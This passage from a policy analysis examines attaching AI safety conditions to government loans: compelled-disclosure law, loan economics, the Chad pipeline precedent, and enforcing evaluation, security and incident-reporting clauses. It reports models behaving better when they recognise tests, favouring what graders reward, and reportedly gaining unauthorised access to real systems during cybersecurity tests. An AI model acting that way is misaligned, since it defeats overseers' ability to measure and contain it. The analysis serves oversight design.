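Disclosure terms raise a further objection because they force a company to say something. Courts usually let governments require businesses to give customers plain facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual and uncontroversial information in advertisements, if the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. But companies have won when the required statement included a judgment as well as facts. In 2015, a federal appeals court struck down a rule that would have made manufacturers describe some products as not "conflict free" if they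 might contain minerals that financed war in central Africa.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The judges thought the law made companies give opinions on controversial subjects. An AI company could make a similar argument against a loan term that required it to publish its views on whether its model might cause a catastrophe.

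The legally safest disclosure term would require the developer to report only facts, and only to the lender. For example, the developer could have to tell the lender within three days if someone copies its model weights. Borrowers already have to report defaults and downgrades in much the same way. Public reports would be more useful to outsiders, but the company would have a stronger objection to them.

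Publishing an AI developer's test results and security reports could also raise a property claim, because they often contain trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker argued that the government had taken its property by disclosing data it had submitted to register its products. The Supreme Court rejected the claim for data submitted when the law already allowed disclosure, but not for data submitted under an earlier promise of confidentiality. A lender that wants to publish a developer's reports should therefore say so in the loan agreement, before the developer submits any.

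## How much could a public loan induce an AI developer to accept?

A developer will accept a loan's conditions only while the loan is worth more to it than the conditions cost. At the rates AI companies pay in late 2026, a large public loan could probably cover the cost of testing and securing models, but not the cost of a long delay in releasing them. If the developer can later borrow cheaply elsewhere, the loan becomes less valuable to it, and it can repay early and drop the conditions. Chad did almost the same thing with the World Bank in 2008.

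### What a cheap loan is worth

Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion from the government for ten years at 6 percent, when private lenders would charge 9 percent. It pays interest every year and repays the $10 billion at the end.

Annual saving = $10 billion × (0.09 − 0.06) = $300 million

If the developer discounts these savings at 9 percent, its private borrowing rate, they are worth about $1.9 billion today.

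Value today = $300 million × (1 − 1.09⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.09 ≈ $1.9 billion

If evaluations and security cost $150 million a year, they use up half of the saving, and the developer should still take the loan. If another condition delayed its models and cost it $500 million a year in lost profit, it should refuse the loan, because the lost profit has a present value of about $3.2 billion, which is more than the loan would save.

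Testing a model costs about the same however much its developer has borrowed, so a larger loan can cover that cost with a smaller interest rate discount. A cost of $150 million a year equals 1.5 percentage points of interest on a $10 billion loan, but 15 points on a $1 billion loan, which is more than any realistic discount would cover. To cover both the safety work and the delay with a 3-point discount, the government would have to lend about $22 billion. That amount is large but not absurd, since DOE has lent more to the subsidiaries of a single utility group.

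The bargain is less attractive for taxpayers. If private lenders charge 9 percent because the loan is that risky, the government gives up about $1.9 billion to get safety work it could pay for directly for about $960 million. Safety conditions therefore make more sense on loans the government wants to make anyway.

### What AI companies pay to borrow

A private rate of 9 percent is realistic for a risky borrower. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, pays an average effective rate of 9.1 percent on its debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *The Price of the Seat*. In September 2026, bonds for a data center leased to CoreWeave sold at a yield of 9.25 percent, about 2.7 percentage points more than similarly rated debt, as Zhao reported in *AI算力融资正被重新定价*.

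Debt that relies on a frontier developer's payments can carry a much lower interest rate if a financially stronger company backs it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest guaranteed part pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5 percent.

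The gap of 2.75 points gives a rough upper limit on what a government guarantee could save, because the guaranteed lenders also get paid first. Since a separate company borrows the money and owns the chips, Anthropic benefits only if the savings lower its lease payments.

The table applies several actual interest rates to the $10 billion example. One is the 7 percent rate on debt that CoreWeave backed with a contract from Meta (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*).

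| Private debt | Rate | Annual saving at a public rate of 6% | Left after $150 million of safety costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds for a data center leased to CoreWeave | 9.25% | $325 million | $175 million |
| Chips for Anthropic, without a guarantee | 8.5% | $250 million | $100 million |
| Lake Mariner, a data center for Anthropic | 7.75% | $175 million | $25 million |
| CoreWeave debt backed by Meta's contract | 7% | $100 million | −$50 million |
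| Chips for Anthropic, guaranteed by Broadcom | 5.75% | −$25 million | −$175 million |

These debts have different lengths and collateral, so the comparison is rough. But a public loan at 6 percent would clearly be useless to a borrower that already had Broadcom's guarantee. Guarantees from Nvidia and Google could also make such a loan useless.

Lenders became more nervous about AI during 2026, which would make public credit more attractive. In July, the annual cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI, reached a record 2.12 percent of the amount insured (Axios, *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*, 2026). In March, CoreWeave borrowed against a Meta contract at 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate (The Energy Mag, *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread*, 2026). By late November, banks were reportedly marketing another loan tied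 to a Meta contract at 3.25 points above a benchmark (Voltgrid News, *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract*, 2026). An extra percentage point on $10 billion of debt would cost $100 million a year.

The largest developers would have less use for a government loan if they got investment-grade credit ratings, because they could probably borrow more cheaply from bond investors. In September, bankers were pressing for OpenAI and Anthropic to get such ratings quickly, according to Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026).

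### Testing is cheaper than waiting

There is little public information on what evaluations and strong security cost a frontier developer, so the $150 million in the example is a guess. Protecting model weights against the best state hackers could cost far more, especially if it slowed the developer's research.

Anthropic could easily afford $150 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. But a $10 billion loan would offer Anthropic little. It would save the company $300 million a year, which is less than two days of revenue, and $10 billion is about 1 percent of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing.

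Anthropic has other sources of money. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand in October. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it completed a share sale in November that raised $81.3 billion. Four technology companies agreed to invest another $26 billion (Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026)). A company in this position might reject a loan because negotiating with the government would take too much of its executives' time, even if the loan would save it money.

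Delays could cost a developer much more than tests would. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz thinks this was partly because its models had fallen behind those of OpenAI and other rivals, though he also mentions concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. If better models had raised growth to 55 percent, Anthropic would have earned about $1.2 billion more in revenue that quarter. Extra computing would have used up some of that, so the lost profit was smaller. Still, $500 million a year seems a modest estimate of the cost of a condition that regularly delayed new models.

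According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic accepts evaluators embedded in its offices but will not slow its work at the frontier unless the rest of the industry does too. A law could reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting by requiring every developer to wait, whereas a loan condition would leave the borrower's rivals free to release their models.

### Who would take the loan?

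The government cannot assume that a typical developer would accept its offer. Economists call this problem adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people or firms its maker least wants. In the following example, the government again offers $10 billion at 6 percent.

| Developer | Private rate | Annual saving | Extra cost of the conditions | Takes the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, and would have to improve its safety | 6.5% | $50 million | $150 million | No |
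| Strong, and already does most of what the loan requires | 6.5% | $50 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Weak, and would have to improve its safety | 12% | $600 million | $150 million | Yes |

The loan goes to a developer that was already careful, so the government gets little new safety work and doesn't reach the developer whose behavior it would most like to change. ESG loans likewise tended to go to companies with good records. A condition requiring embedded evaluators would change little at Anthropic today, though it might stop the company from dropping them later.

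Lending to a financially weak developer could improve safety, because a company short of money may be especially tempted to skip tests. But such a developer is also the most likely to default, and it may not have the most capable models. The government might therefore take on a lot of financial risk to make a less important model safer.

Debt market conditions make this sorting likely. Lower-rated companies building data centers have struggled to borrow, and one, CleanSpark, had to offer investors big concessions, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Cape Fear Advisors puts the rates on equipment loans to Fermi, another company planning a data center campus, at 12.3 to 16.9 percent. These companies have the most to gain from public credit, but they do not train frontier models.

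### When the borrower no longer needs the loan

Suppose that after three years the developer in the first example has become a less risky borrower, and private lenders offer it 6.5 percent. The government loan now saves it only $50 million a year. At a discount rate of 6.5 percent, the remaining seven years of savings are worth about $270 million, while the remaining safety work would cost about $820 million. The developer would gain about $550 million by refinancing privately and dropping the conditions.

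Tesla repaid its government loan years early, and some banks repaid their bailout money partly to escape pay limits. An AI developer's finances can change even faster. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from roughly $9 billion in late 2025 to over $47 billion about five months later, in May 2026. A government that negotiated a ten-year loan with Anthropic in 2025 would have faced a financially much stronger company within months.

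Private lenders are likely to offer a developer better rates when its models are selling well, which is often when the models have become more capable. The government could therefore lose its safety conditions just as they became more important.

### How Chad escaped its loan conditions

Chad, a poor, landlocked country in central Africa, had oil that companies had left undeveloped for three decades. A group led by ExxonMobil planned a 1,070-kilometer pipeline through Cameroon to the coast. ExxonMobil wanted the World Bank to take part before it went ahead, according to the Global Greengrants Fund (2008).

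The World Bank lent Chad about $140 million for a pipeline that cost $4.2 billion. It had much more influence than its 3 percent share would suggest because, as Gould and Winters explain in *Petroleum blues*, it was the gatekeeper for other investors.

In return for the loan, Chad passed a law on how it would spend its oil money. The law reserved 82 percent for education, health, rural development and similar purposes, according to the Halifax Initiative's *Bank pulls out of disastrous Chad-Cameroon pipeline*. It also set up a savings fund for future generations.

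Chad started exporting oil in July 2003. In December 2005, its parliament loosened the law, abolished the savings fund and allowed the government to spend more of the money on arms. The Bank responded on January 6, 2006, by withholding new loans and grants and suspending about $124 million in payments, as the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006) reports.

Chad then threatened to stop its oil exports. Mekay (2006) writes that the Bank backed down three days before Chad's deadline. In July, the two sides signed a new agreement in which Chad promised to spend 70 percent of its revenue on reducing poverty. GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters* reports that critics complained the agreement did not repair the damage to the original law.

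Chad did not keep the new promise either, according to the World Bank (2008). After talks in August 2008, Chad agreed to repay its pipeline loans early, and it finished by September 5. The final payment that let it leave the agreement was $65.7 million, less than 5 percent of the $1.4 billion in oil revenue it expected that year, according to figures in Sudan Tribune's *World Bank cancels funding of Chadian oil pipeline* (2008).

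The Bank could have contested Chad's exit, but, as Crisis Group points out, it would have faced a long and uncertain dispute. The Bank got its money back, but its Independent Evaluation Group (2009) concluded that the program did not achieve its main goal of reducing poverty and improving governance, even though the pipeline was a technical and financial success. The evaluators mostly blamed the government's lack of commitment.

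Temporary conditions can still do some good while they last. The same evaluation found that the Bank's involvement led to stronger environmental and social protection and more spending on priorities such as health and education than Chad would otherwise have had.

### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" for a similar change in bargaining power between multinational companies and the countries they invested in. A company can demand low taxes before it builds a mine, because the country wants the investment. Once the mine is built, the company cannot easily move it, so the country can raise the taxes.

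Gould and Winters (2007), in *An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad*, use this idea to explain why the World Bank had to renegotiate. They draw on a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in which two sides take turns making offers and both lose from delay. The side that loses less from waiting gets more. Chad badly needed the Bank before the pipeline was built, but by 2006 it had a working pipeline and its own income.

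The outcome in Chad counted against the theory that the country would keep its promises because it would want more loans later. *Project Financing and Political Risk Mitigation* describes this theory and treats the pipeline as an important test of it. By November 2008, two months after the Bank had pulled out, American diplomats were reporting that its relations with Chad would soon return to normal (US Embassy in N'Djamena's *World Bank Ends Chad Visit On High Note* (2008)). The Bank restarted its aid programs in 2009. It had good reasons to help one of the world's poorest countries, but resuming aid also meant that Chad lost little by leaving the arrangement.

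An AI developer is weaker than Chad in one respect, because it cannot change the law its lender relies on. But if its contract lets it repay early, it may not have to break any promises. The government would also find it hard to threaten the developer with the loss of future loans if the developer no longer wanted any.

### Ways to make the conditions last

The lender could charge a fee for early repayment. In the example, the developer would gain about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the loan, by repaying after three years, so a fee larger than that should persuade it to keep the loan. The fee could fall each year as less safety work remained. It should also apply when the lender demands repayment because of a breach, because otherwise the developer could avoid the fee by breaking a condition on purpose. A developer would still pay the fee to escape a condition that cost more.

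The government could also write safety terms that survive repayment. The pandemic loans' ban on share buybacks, for example, continued for a year after a borrower repaid. A safety term could similarly last for a fixed number of years, whether or not the developer still owed money. But after repayment, the government could no longer withhold draws or call in the debt, so it would need another penalty, such as a fixed payment for each missed test. US courts usually refuse to enforce a contractual payment that is meant to punish rather than compensate, so Congress might have to authorize the penalty.

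A developer that expects its credit to improve might also refuse a ten-year commitment. If the developer in the example knew that its private rate would fall to 6.5 percent after three years, the loan would be worth about $950 million to it at signing. Ten years of safety work would cost about $960 million, so it would turn the loan down. It would also refuse if the fee for leaving early were large enough to keep it in for all ten years. If the commitment lasted five years, the safety work would cost about $580 million, and the developer would probably accept.

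The lender can also require safety measures that last after the loan is repaid. A secure data center, for example, keeps most of its physical protections after the owner refinances. A lender that expects early repayment should therefore require expensive construction and equipment at the start, while it still has money to pay out. This would help with security more than with testing, because each new model needs new tests and a developer can stop running them the day after it refinances.

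The government might get more lasting influence by offering something that private lenders can't. Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier computing in the near term, since investors lent nearly $50 billion for a buildout that Anthropic announced when it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue. Ready-to-use sites are scarcer because they need permits, equipment and a large grid connection. If a public site let a developer open a data center a year earlier, and that was worth $1 billion, the developer might accept safety conditions even if they caused a delay that cost it $500 million.

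A lease can also last as long as the developer uses the site, and refinancing doesn't end the developer's need for electricity. But the developer can look for other sites. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's buildout already includes five data center projects and that the company is also backing a project in Norway, though lenders there demanded high interest rates.

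If the government leased out public land, the obsolescing bargain could even work in its favor. Like the owner of Vernon's mine, a company that has spent billions of dollars building on that land can't take the buildings with it. The company would foresee this and probably insist on fixed lease terms before it started building, so the government would need to include any safety conditions from the beginning. But if a data center company owned the buildings, the AI developer could still leave when its own lease ended.

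## Could evaluations, security and incident disclosure be written into a loan and checked?

A lender could write evaluations, security and incident disclosure into a loan, and could check whether the developer ran a test, let evaluators in or reported a theft on time. But nobody can yet reliably show that a frontier model is safe or that its weights are impossible to steal. A workable loan would therefore mostly require specific actions, with the harshest penalties reserved for lying and for shutting evaluators out.

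### What developers must already do

Large developers already have some legal duties in all three areas. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has covered the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026.

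| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize the results before release | Broadly the same | Evaluate models by up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave |
| Security | Explain in the framework how the company protects unreleased weights | Broadly the same | Protect the model and its hardware adequately |
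| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report serious incidents without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California mostly holds a developer to a framework that the developer writes itself, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. The fines are also small for a company like Anthropic, which earns $1 million in about eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. The EU's fines can be far larger, but its law describes the duties in general terms.

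A loan condition that only repeated these laws would add little beyond a second penalty, although it would still bind the borrower if a legislature repealed the laws. A condition would be more useful if it set a minimum standard, gave outsiders access or covered events that the laws leave out.

### A duty to test or a duty to be safe

An evaluation clause could read like this:

> The borrower will test each frontier model for the dangers listed in Schedule A before releasing it or using it widely inside the company. The borrower will give the lender's evaluators the access listed in Schedule B and let them send the lender their full report.

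The lender's evaluators would check compliance. The borrower would be in breach if it skipped a test, released the model before the evaluators had finished or refused them access, but not just because the model later turned out to be dangerous.

A lender would struggle to enforce a clause saying "the borrower will release only safe models", even though it sounds stronger than a specific requirement. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles like this with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a named testing protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce, and companies know what they have to do. But the rules can go out of date quickly, and companies may treat compliance as a formality.

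Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators start with principles, closely supervise how developers follow them, and add more rules over time. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. A loan office may be bad at both. It also has to decide before every draw whether the borrower has complied, so it needs more specific terms than a regulator does.

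Any list of tests in a ten-year loan contract would become outdated before the loan ended. The contract could cap the borrower's spending on testing and let the evaluators update the list twice a year. The borrower would then know the maximum cost of testing, though not exactly what it would involve.

A safety case is a compromise between the two kinds of duty. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, and an independent reviewer examines it, initially assuming that the system is unsafe. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases.

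One of their illustrations counts a model as unacceptably risky if it has at least a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Nobody could confirm by observation alone that a model meets this limit, because an observer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to be 95 percent confident that the risk was below it.

Years needed ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30 million

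The developer would have to rely on indirect arguments instead, for example that the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm. A loan could require the developer to submit a safety case and answer the reviewer's criticisms in writing, without making the reviewer's agreement a condition of the loan. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can give false assurance and that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work.

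A developer could follow the wording of the sample clause without meeting its purpose. It might test a weakened version of the model, give evaluators only two days, or test only the finished product after months of using it internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models. The behavior arose much earlier in development. For these reasons, the sample clause covers internal use, and Schedule B should include earlier versions of the model and a minimum testing period.

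### Why a bad result should not trigger default

Recent reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how hard it would be to decide whether a model had "passed". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

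They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Whether the company had met a loan condition would therefore have depended on how the clause was worded. It would have met a requirement that its models pose low risk, but not a requirement to show this convincingly.

Similarly, METR (2026) had agreed in the spring that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but had found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. A loan officer who read only the conclusion would not have learned about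 these problems with the evidence.

Numerical thresholds create a different problem, because it can be unclear whether a developer has crossed one. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report called it plausible that the true figure was above two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

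If a $10 billion loan went into default when AI's measured speedup of research reached 2.0, the developer would have a strong incentive to choose whichever method produced 1.97. Financial covenants also have sharp limits, but accounting rules mostly settle how to calculate a company's net worth. No equivalent rules exist for measuring how much AI speeds up research.

Developers can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy since its previous report. Such an update may be justified, but if a covenant only requires the borrower to follow its safety policy, the borrower can avoid a breach by rewriting the policy. The contract should name a dated version of the policy and require the lender's consent for any change that weakens it.

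Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks but recognizes 90 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those.

Misbehavior the evaluators see = 5% × 0.10 = 0.5%

The model would pass a test with a 1 percent limit even though its real rate was five times the limit. Anthropic says one limitation of the report is that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of being tested and overseen affects how models behave.

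The same joint work found that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) progresses, models can increasingly favor what a grader rewards over what users ask for. If a developer trained its models on the lender's tests to avoid default, the models could score better without becoming any safer.

A lender should still act on a bad result, for example by requiring the developer to run more tests or to explain in writing what safeguards it will add before release. The developer would be in breach only if it skipped those steps. Because it could report a bad result and keep its loan, it would have much less reason to manipulate the tests.

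### What evaluators can see

A lender could copy terms from two large developers that have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised something similar. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

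Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement, with METR, in October. OpenAI followed in November with four organizations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of the arrangements differ a lot in what evaluators can see and publish.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings |
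| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only internally |

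*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto, and *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the company's right to redact. Anthropic lost the veto only recently. It still had one over the October review of its misalignment report, which METR staff began under older terms, although Jurkovic and colleagues say the company redacted nothing.

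OpenAI's other two evaluators are METR, which will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) likens this to contract work. He welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects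 to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This rule is a reasonable way to prevent evaluators from publishing rumors, but it also lets OpenAI delay or weaken the most awkward findings.

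A loan could improve on these agreements by giving the lender the unredacted report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the complete findings. Redactions in the public version would matter less if a government lender could read the full report, but the lender would need staff who can understand it and the means to keep it secret.

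The loan could also make it harder for a developer to withdraw an evaluator's access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't really check Anthropic, because it has too few staff and the company can revoke its authority at will. Under a loan covenant, revoking access would be a breach. However, a covenant wouldn't give METR more staff or address Gyges' other complaint, that METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

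The borrower pays DOE's outside advisers, but they work only for DOE. Using the same arrangement for evaluators would help somewhat with independence. Transluce accepts computing and office space from OpenAI but no other payment, so it would probably have to change that policy or find other funding to take part.

Every additional evaluator also gives attackers another target. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses (METR 2026). The lender's contract with evaluators should therefore include security terms.

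### Auditing security

A security clause could be more precise:

> Within 18 months, the borrower will meet Security Level 3 for every copy of its frontier model weights. Each year an auditor working for the lender will inspect the controls, and a separate team will try to break in.

The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND. Each level describes the strongest attackers a developer could probably stop.

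| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and dishonest insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in an ordinary operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The best state hackers in a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

Level 3 would leave the weights exposed to a determined foreign government, the threat that worried IFP most. But the highest level would require help from intelligence agencies and some technology that RAND thought didn't exist yet. A lender could start at Level 3 and require a plan for reaching Level 4.

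The lender would have to turn a security level, such as being able to stop any attacker with $1 million, into a list of controls, because an auditor can't check the level directly. For example, the developer might have to limit how many people can copy the model weights, require two people to approve each transfer, record every access and restrict how fast data can leave the servers. Existing certifications, such as ISO 27001 and the Defense Department's scheme for contractors, cover many general controls, but they weren't designed to protect model weights.

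The developer could get a better audit result than its security warrants by narrowing what the auditor examines. For example, it might store one copy of the weights very securely while researchers use other copies on ordinary servers. The sample clause therefore covers every copy, and the borrower should have to keep an inventory of copies that the auditor can compare with the borrower's computer logs.

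Someone may still be able to steal a model's weights even if the developer passes a security audit. Suppose the lender's team tries to break in ten times and fails every time. If each attempt has the same chance of success, that chance could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

Highest plausible chance of success = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Real attackers may also have more time and money than the lender's team. Compliance should therefore depend on whether the controls were in place, regardless of whether a theft occurred. A missing control would breach the loan terms, and the borrower would have 30 to 90 days to fix it, as in Constellation's cybersecurity covenant. If the borrower knowingly certified a control it didn't have, it could also face a false claims case.

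The controls need to prevent models from accessing outside systems without permission, as well as protect against theft. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company had built the test environment and accidentally left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the unauthorized access to a failure of operational security, along with flaws in the models. An audit of Anthropic's own servers could have missed the mistake because a contractor made it.

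A loan would add the most to existing law in the area of security. California requires a developer to describe its protections, and the EU requires adequate ones, but neither law sets a RAND security level. The loan could set one and help pay for meeting it, which makes it more reasonable to demand expensive controls.

### The disclosure trap

A developer has a strong reason to hide the theft of a model if reporting it triggers default, even though a lender might think the theft is serious enough to justify calling in the loan.

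Suppose that losing the loan would cost the developer $1.9 billion, the value of the cheap loan in the earlier example. The developer discovers a theft and thinks the lender has a 20 percent chance of finding out if the developer doesn't report it.

Cost of reporting = $1.9 billion

Expected cost of hiding = $1.9 billion × 0.20 = $380 million

The developer would save about $1.5 billion on average by keeping quiet. The lender would also lose the information when it was most useful, while other agencies might still have time to limit the damage.

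The answer is to penalize late reporting instead of the incident:

> The borrower will tell the lender within 72 hours of discovering that someone has copied its model weights without permission, or that one of its models has accessed outside systems without permission or evaded the borrower's controls. An incident that the borrower reports on time is not a default.

Reporting an incident would still have a cost, such as bad publicity. If that cost were $50 million, and a developer that hid the incident had a 20 percent chance of facing both that cost and a penalty, the penalty would need to exceed $200 million for reporting to be cheaper on average.

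Penalty needed = $50 million ÷ 0.20 − $50 million = $200 million

If the chance of discovery were 50 percent, a $50 million penalty would be enough. Whistleblower rewards and better monitoring would therefore let the lender use smaller penalties.

Aviation has a similar arrangement. American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't fine or suspend pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. There are only a few AI developers, though, so it would be hard to keep a published report anonymous.

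Under the clause, a developer could still avoid discovering incidents. In a note on what companies should share about risks, METR acknowledges that disclosure duties can discourage companies from looking for risks, according to a PulseAugur summary. A loan should therefore require the borrower to keep detailed logs and search them regularly.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the searches need to be thorough. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering files for METR, it discovered records it had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other incidents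 as serious.

A disclosure deadline that ran from the date of the incident would have punished Anthropic for disclosing the January case in September, while one that runs from discovery rewards it for continuing to look. The episode also suggests that outside evaluators can help uncover incidents before they read any files, because the company has to collect and check the files it gives them.

Sometimes the evaluator learns of an incident first. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does in such tests.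 Evaluators should be able to report incidents directly to the lender, and the loan agreement should specify who is responsible if a test the lender required causes harm.

Protection for honest reporting also needs limits. Otherwise, a developer could technically comply by reporting the same security hole every month and never fixing it. The lender should be able to require a repair plan after each incident, and failing to carry out the plan should be a breach. Constellation's wage rule works much like this.

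The sample clause would cover events that state law leaves out. Under California's SB 53, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and used them for research, the developer might not have to report the theft to the state. The EU's voluntary code of practice is stricter and gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach involving a model, including stolen weights.

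A lender can promise only that it won't call a default. It can't stop victims from suing or other agencies from investigating, so the developer's lawyers might still advise it to delay reporting an incident. Congress could prevent others from using a prompt report as evidence against the developer, but it shouldn't excuse the developer from paying for the harm itself, because that would weaken the developer's incentive to prevent the next incident.

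### When the borrower is not the developer

In most current deals, a utility or data center company would sign the loan, so the safety terms would have to reach the developer through a flow-down clause. The simplest version would put the three sample clauses into the data center lease. But the data center company, as landlord, would have to enforce them, and it has no special expertise in judging a model's dangers. It also has little reason to upset the tenant whose rent repays its loan.

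A direct agreement between the lender and the developer would work better:

> The borrower will provide computing for training frontier models only to companies that have signed the safety agreement in Schedule C with the lender.

The data center company would have one easily checked duty, to refuse tenants that haven't signed. The developer would owe the testing, security and reporting duties directly to the lender. If a cloud company operated between the data center company and the developer, as Fluidstack does in Louisiana, the clause would also need to cover the cloud company's customers.

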